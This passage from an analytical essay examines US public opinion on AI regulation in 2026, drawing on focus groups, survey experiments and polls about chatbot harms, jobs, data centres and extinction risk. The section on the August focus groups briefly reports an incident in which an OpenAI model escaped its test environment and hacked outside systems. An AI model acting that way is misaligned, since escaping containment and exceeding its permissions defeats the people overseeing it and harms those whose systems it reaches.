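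The script started with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with six proposals. Three were frontier AI rules in the strict sense: government testing of AI systems, reports of worrying incidents, and a way to switch off a system in a crisis. The others were tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and more say for residents over data centres.

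In the July round, participants backed all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, concern about chatbots could lead people to support frontier rules without first turning into fear of extinction, which matters for both hypotheses. People may simply think that a powerful product should be tested, as they do with medicines. Conservatives were more favourable towards specific measures than towards the idea of "more regulation".

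The July script tried to make catastrophe plausible with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. The warnings convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced them with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Participants no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

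Engagious had expected that present-day worries would make the script credible enough to get people concerned about catastrophic risks, but in July this apparently didn't happen. That counts against the stronger form of the spread hypothesis, in which a story about a child and a chatbot makes people fear much larger dangers. An event involving a frontier model seems to have prompted concern about catastrophic risks instead.

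The evidence is thin, though. Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, such as adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the difference. The firm also had no comparison group that heard only about chatbots and children, or one that heard nothing. People who have just heard a one-sided case for six rules are also likely to agree with them. Engagious also tested a script with the opposing view, and participants found its claims about health and growth hard to believe, but the firm wrote that script itself, and it may have been weaker than what the industry would write.

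### Making a risk feel close

Campaigners who use one family's story rely on the idea that making a risk feel close will build support for a policy. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The As-If Machine*, using cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites rather than AI risk. Participants worked with an AI system for a few minutes to write a story about how the event would affect their own lives. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

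Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations more than reading the ready-made one. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person to about the 64th percentile of the comparison group. The effects on policy attitudes were much less even:

| Effect of writing the personal story (standard deviations) | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attacks (894 people) |
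|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

A risk can therefore feel much closer to people without changing what they want the government to do. For science funding, the change in attitudes came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger effects for satellites partly because the topic divides the parties less. They also used different attitude questions in the second experiment, which could explain some of the gap.

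Frontier AI is unfamiliar to most people and not yet very partisan, so it may be more like satellites than science funding. But in both experiments the story and the policy were about the same risk, whereas a story about a chatbot and a teenager involves a different risk from the one frontier AI rules address.

Research on episodic frames suggests that this mismatch matters. In Slater's experiment, news stories that blamed alcohol for a crash or crime raised support for enforcing existing laws but not for new ones. By analogy, a report on one death linked to a chatbot might raise support for punishing the company or protecting teenagers without changing views on frontier models. Individual stories can also be ineffective. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, the message that lowered the mental health theme's results was a first-person account of a good AI therapist that left the speaker doubting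 what was real.

### Broad support for rules

After the Raines sued OpenAI, the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reported a poll of 2,000 adults that the institute ran with YouGov. About 90% wanted to ban chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, and 90% thought families should be able to sue if an AI product contributed to a child's suicide. The institute, which campaigns for such rules, called the result a mandate.

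The poll did not ask about frontier AI rules. It asked whether Congress should prioritize protecting children from AI or stopping states from passing laws that could burden technology companies, and 90% chose protecting children. The wording would make it hard for almost anyone to choose otherwise. The question also presented the two as alternatives, whereas the White House offered them as a package, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept both together.

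Opinion on AI in general is nearly as one-sided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that, in the same survey, even 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact agreed.

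However, few people would object to human control as a goal in a survey. Outside testing and incident reports are ways to pursue that goal, but they cost money and might slow down products people like. A poll about those measures that included their drawbacks would be a better gauge of demand for frontier rules.

Two academic studies bear on the hypotheses more directly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Participants chose a proposal that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first, and this preference was much the same for AI in the workplace, policing and war. People seem to have a general attitude to AI safety across very different uses, as the spread hypothesis requires. The preference was also stronger among those who expected AI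 to affect them personally. But the study did not include chatbots or frontier models, and it shows only that the attitudes are correlated, not that changing one would change the others.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Support for legal requirements on AI was strongly correlated with whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. If people judge the need for new law by what they think of existing law, a chatbot law that looks adequate could weaken demand for wider AI rules. But this is one survey, and a general dislike of regulation would affect answers to both questions.

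### Human survival, and what voters rank first

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited people and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

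That figure depends a good deal on the question. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, only 41% were concerned that a technology of any kind "will cause the end of the human race". Since AI is a technology, that share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI alone. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to a panel, a method Roser avoids because it can bias results, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between "could potentially threaten" and "will cause". People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

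Salience is far lower. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. That leaves 2% who did both:

27% − 25% = 2% of all voters

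2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% of those who think extinction likely

Voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity were therefore hardly more likely than voters in general to rank it as a top issue. Because the percentages are rounded, the true share who did so could be about 4% to 11%, but even 11% is low. Either many people who call extinction likely don't really believe it, or they believe it but don't connect it with how they vote.

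Issues other than AI led voters' priorities before and during the November elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. AP-NORC also found living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports.

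AI may have had a political effect despite its low rank. Congress acted on drunk driving in 1984, though presumably few voters put it above the economy. But the low rank does mean that a legislator who ignores frontier AI rules has little to fear from most of the 64% who think AI is moving too fast. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

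Many of these opinions may also be loosely held. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that AI isn't "very front of mind" for the public, and that around a fifth of people say they aren't sure on some questions. Such views can shift quickly in either direction in response to events.

### Other reasons to want AI rules in late 2026

Long-running polling gives little sign that the chatbot deaths made Americans much more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, then 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Nearly all of the rise came before Setzer's mother filed her lawsuit, and the figure hardly moved after both of the best-known cases became national news.

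A broad question like this could miss a change in how strongly people feel or in what they want done. Answers did change in a different survey series, by Bentley University and Gallup. Nearly four in ten Americans said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The Raine lawsuit is only one of several possible causes within that year.

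Jobs are probably the strongest of them. Nearly eight in ten people in the same survey expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI's effect on jobs and its overall impact had cooled most among young adults, the group now looking for their first jobs. Messages about jobs also performed best in the message test. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is a stream of self-driving trucks on the motorway he works on. He wants government action, but that may mean protection for drivers rather than a safety test for frontier models. Fear of unemployment could lead people to support only a narrow remedy, just as easily as fear for children could.

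Data centres are the most concrete grievance, because residents can see both the buildings and their monthly electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly bill. EconoTimes cites a later poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. This opposition gives politicians a reason to talk about AI, and some opponents may want to slow the whole industry, but a council can resolve the local complaint by refusing planning permission, without addressing the safety of frontier AI.

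Security incidents are a better match for frontier rules, since incident reports and outside testing are meant for such events. The reaction in Engagious' August groups suggests that news of these incidents could have a strong effect. But most participants had never heard of the incident, so it can't have done much to create the demand that polls had found by then. News coverage in the autumn may have changed that.

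Company insiders have also warned about the pace of AI, and by September the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, in the middle of these warnings. A week later, AP-NORC put the share of people who think AI is moving too fast at 64%, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put it at 63% in February. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but if the warnings had greatly increased this share, the difference should be larger than one point.

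Insiders' warnings may have changed who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll the gap was 22 points, with Republicans down to 54%. President Trump had spoken out against a slowdown by then, and Republican voters may have followed. Some of the change could also be due to comparing polls from different pollsters. If the change is real, insiders' warnings could draw more attention to frontier AI rules but also make them more partisan, and so harder to pass in a divided Congress. Chatbot rules for children have so far avoided this partisan split.

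Concern about losing control of AI doesn't depend on American news alone. In a June poll in 15 countries, people often mentioned lost jobs, misuse and loss of human control, and many described scenarios where AI "takes control" (GZERO Media, 2026). Few of those countries had anything like the publicity that the Setzer and Raine cases received in the United States.

The polls suggest that the chatbot deaths contributed fairly little to the demand for frontier rules. Most of the concern predates the lawsuits, and jobs seem to account for more of the later concern than the deaths do. The deaths may have had more influence on which AI laws legislators passed first. These conclusions are tentative because pollsters didn't ask people what had changed their minds, and people often can't say.

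### A study that could separate the causes

A survey experiment could test both hypotheses and the rival causes at once. Researchers would run it in states that have already passed a chatbot law, so they could truthfully tell participants about the law, and many would be hearing of it for the first time. They would randomly assign each participant to read one of seven articles: an unrelated article, a news story about a chatbot death, the same story with a paragraph about the state's new law, or a story about one of four other topics (job losses, data centres, a security incident or an insider's warning).

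All participants would then say whether they support specific chatbot and frontier rules, with their likely costs stated, and rank AI against other issues. If the story about a death raises support for frontier rules compared with the unrelated article, concern about chatbots extends to wider AI safety. If adding the paragraph about the law lowers that support or moves AI down the ranking, a narrow law satisfies at least part of the demand for regulation. The remaining groups would show how the death's effect compares with that of the other causes.

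The study would have to be large. Under the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of people needed in each group to detect a rise from a share p to a share q is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Detecting a rise in support from 65% to 70% would require about 1,370 people per group. Detecting a rise from 6% to 8% in the share who put AI in their top two issues would require about 2,550 per group, or nearly 18,000 across seven groups. That is more people than in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined, but still feasible. The researchers should also offer participants the chance to write to a legislator, and repeat the questions a month later, since one article may have no lasting effect.

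An experiment still can't reproduce a year of news coverage. Comparing states would be a rougher test, but it would capture the effects of real coverage, and it is possible because states passed their chatbot laws at different times. Researchers with regular polls in every state could check whether support for frontier rules, and how highly voters ranked AI among issues, fell after a state passed its law compared with states that had none yet. Insiders' warnings and security incidents are national news and would affect both groups of states, so their effects should largely cancel out. The main difficulty is that most residents probably don't know whether their state has a chatbot law, so passing one wouldn't satisfy their concerns.
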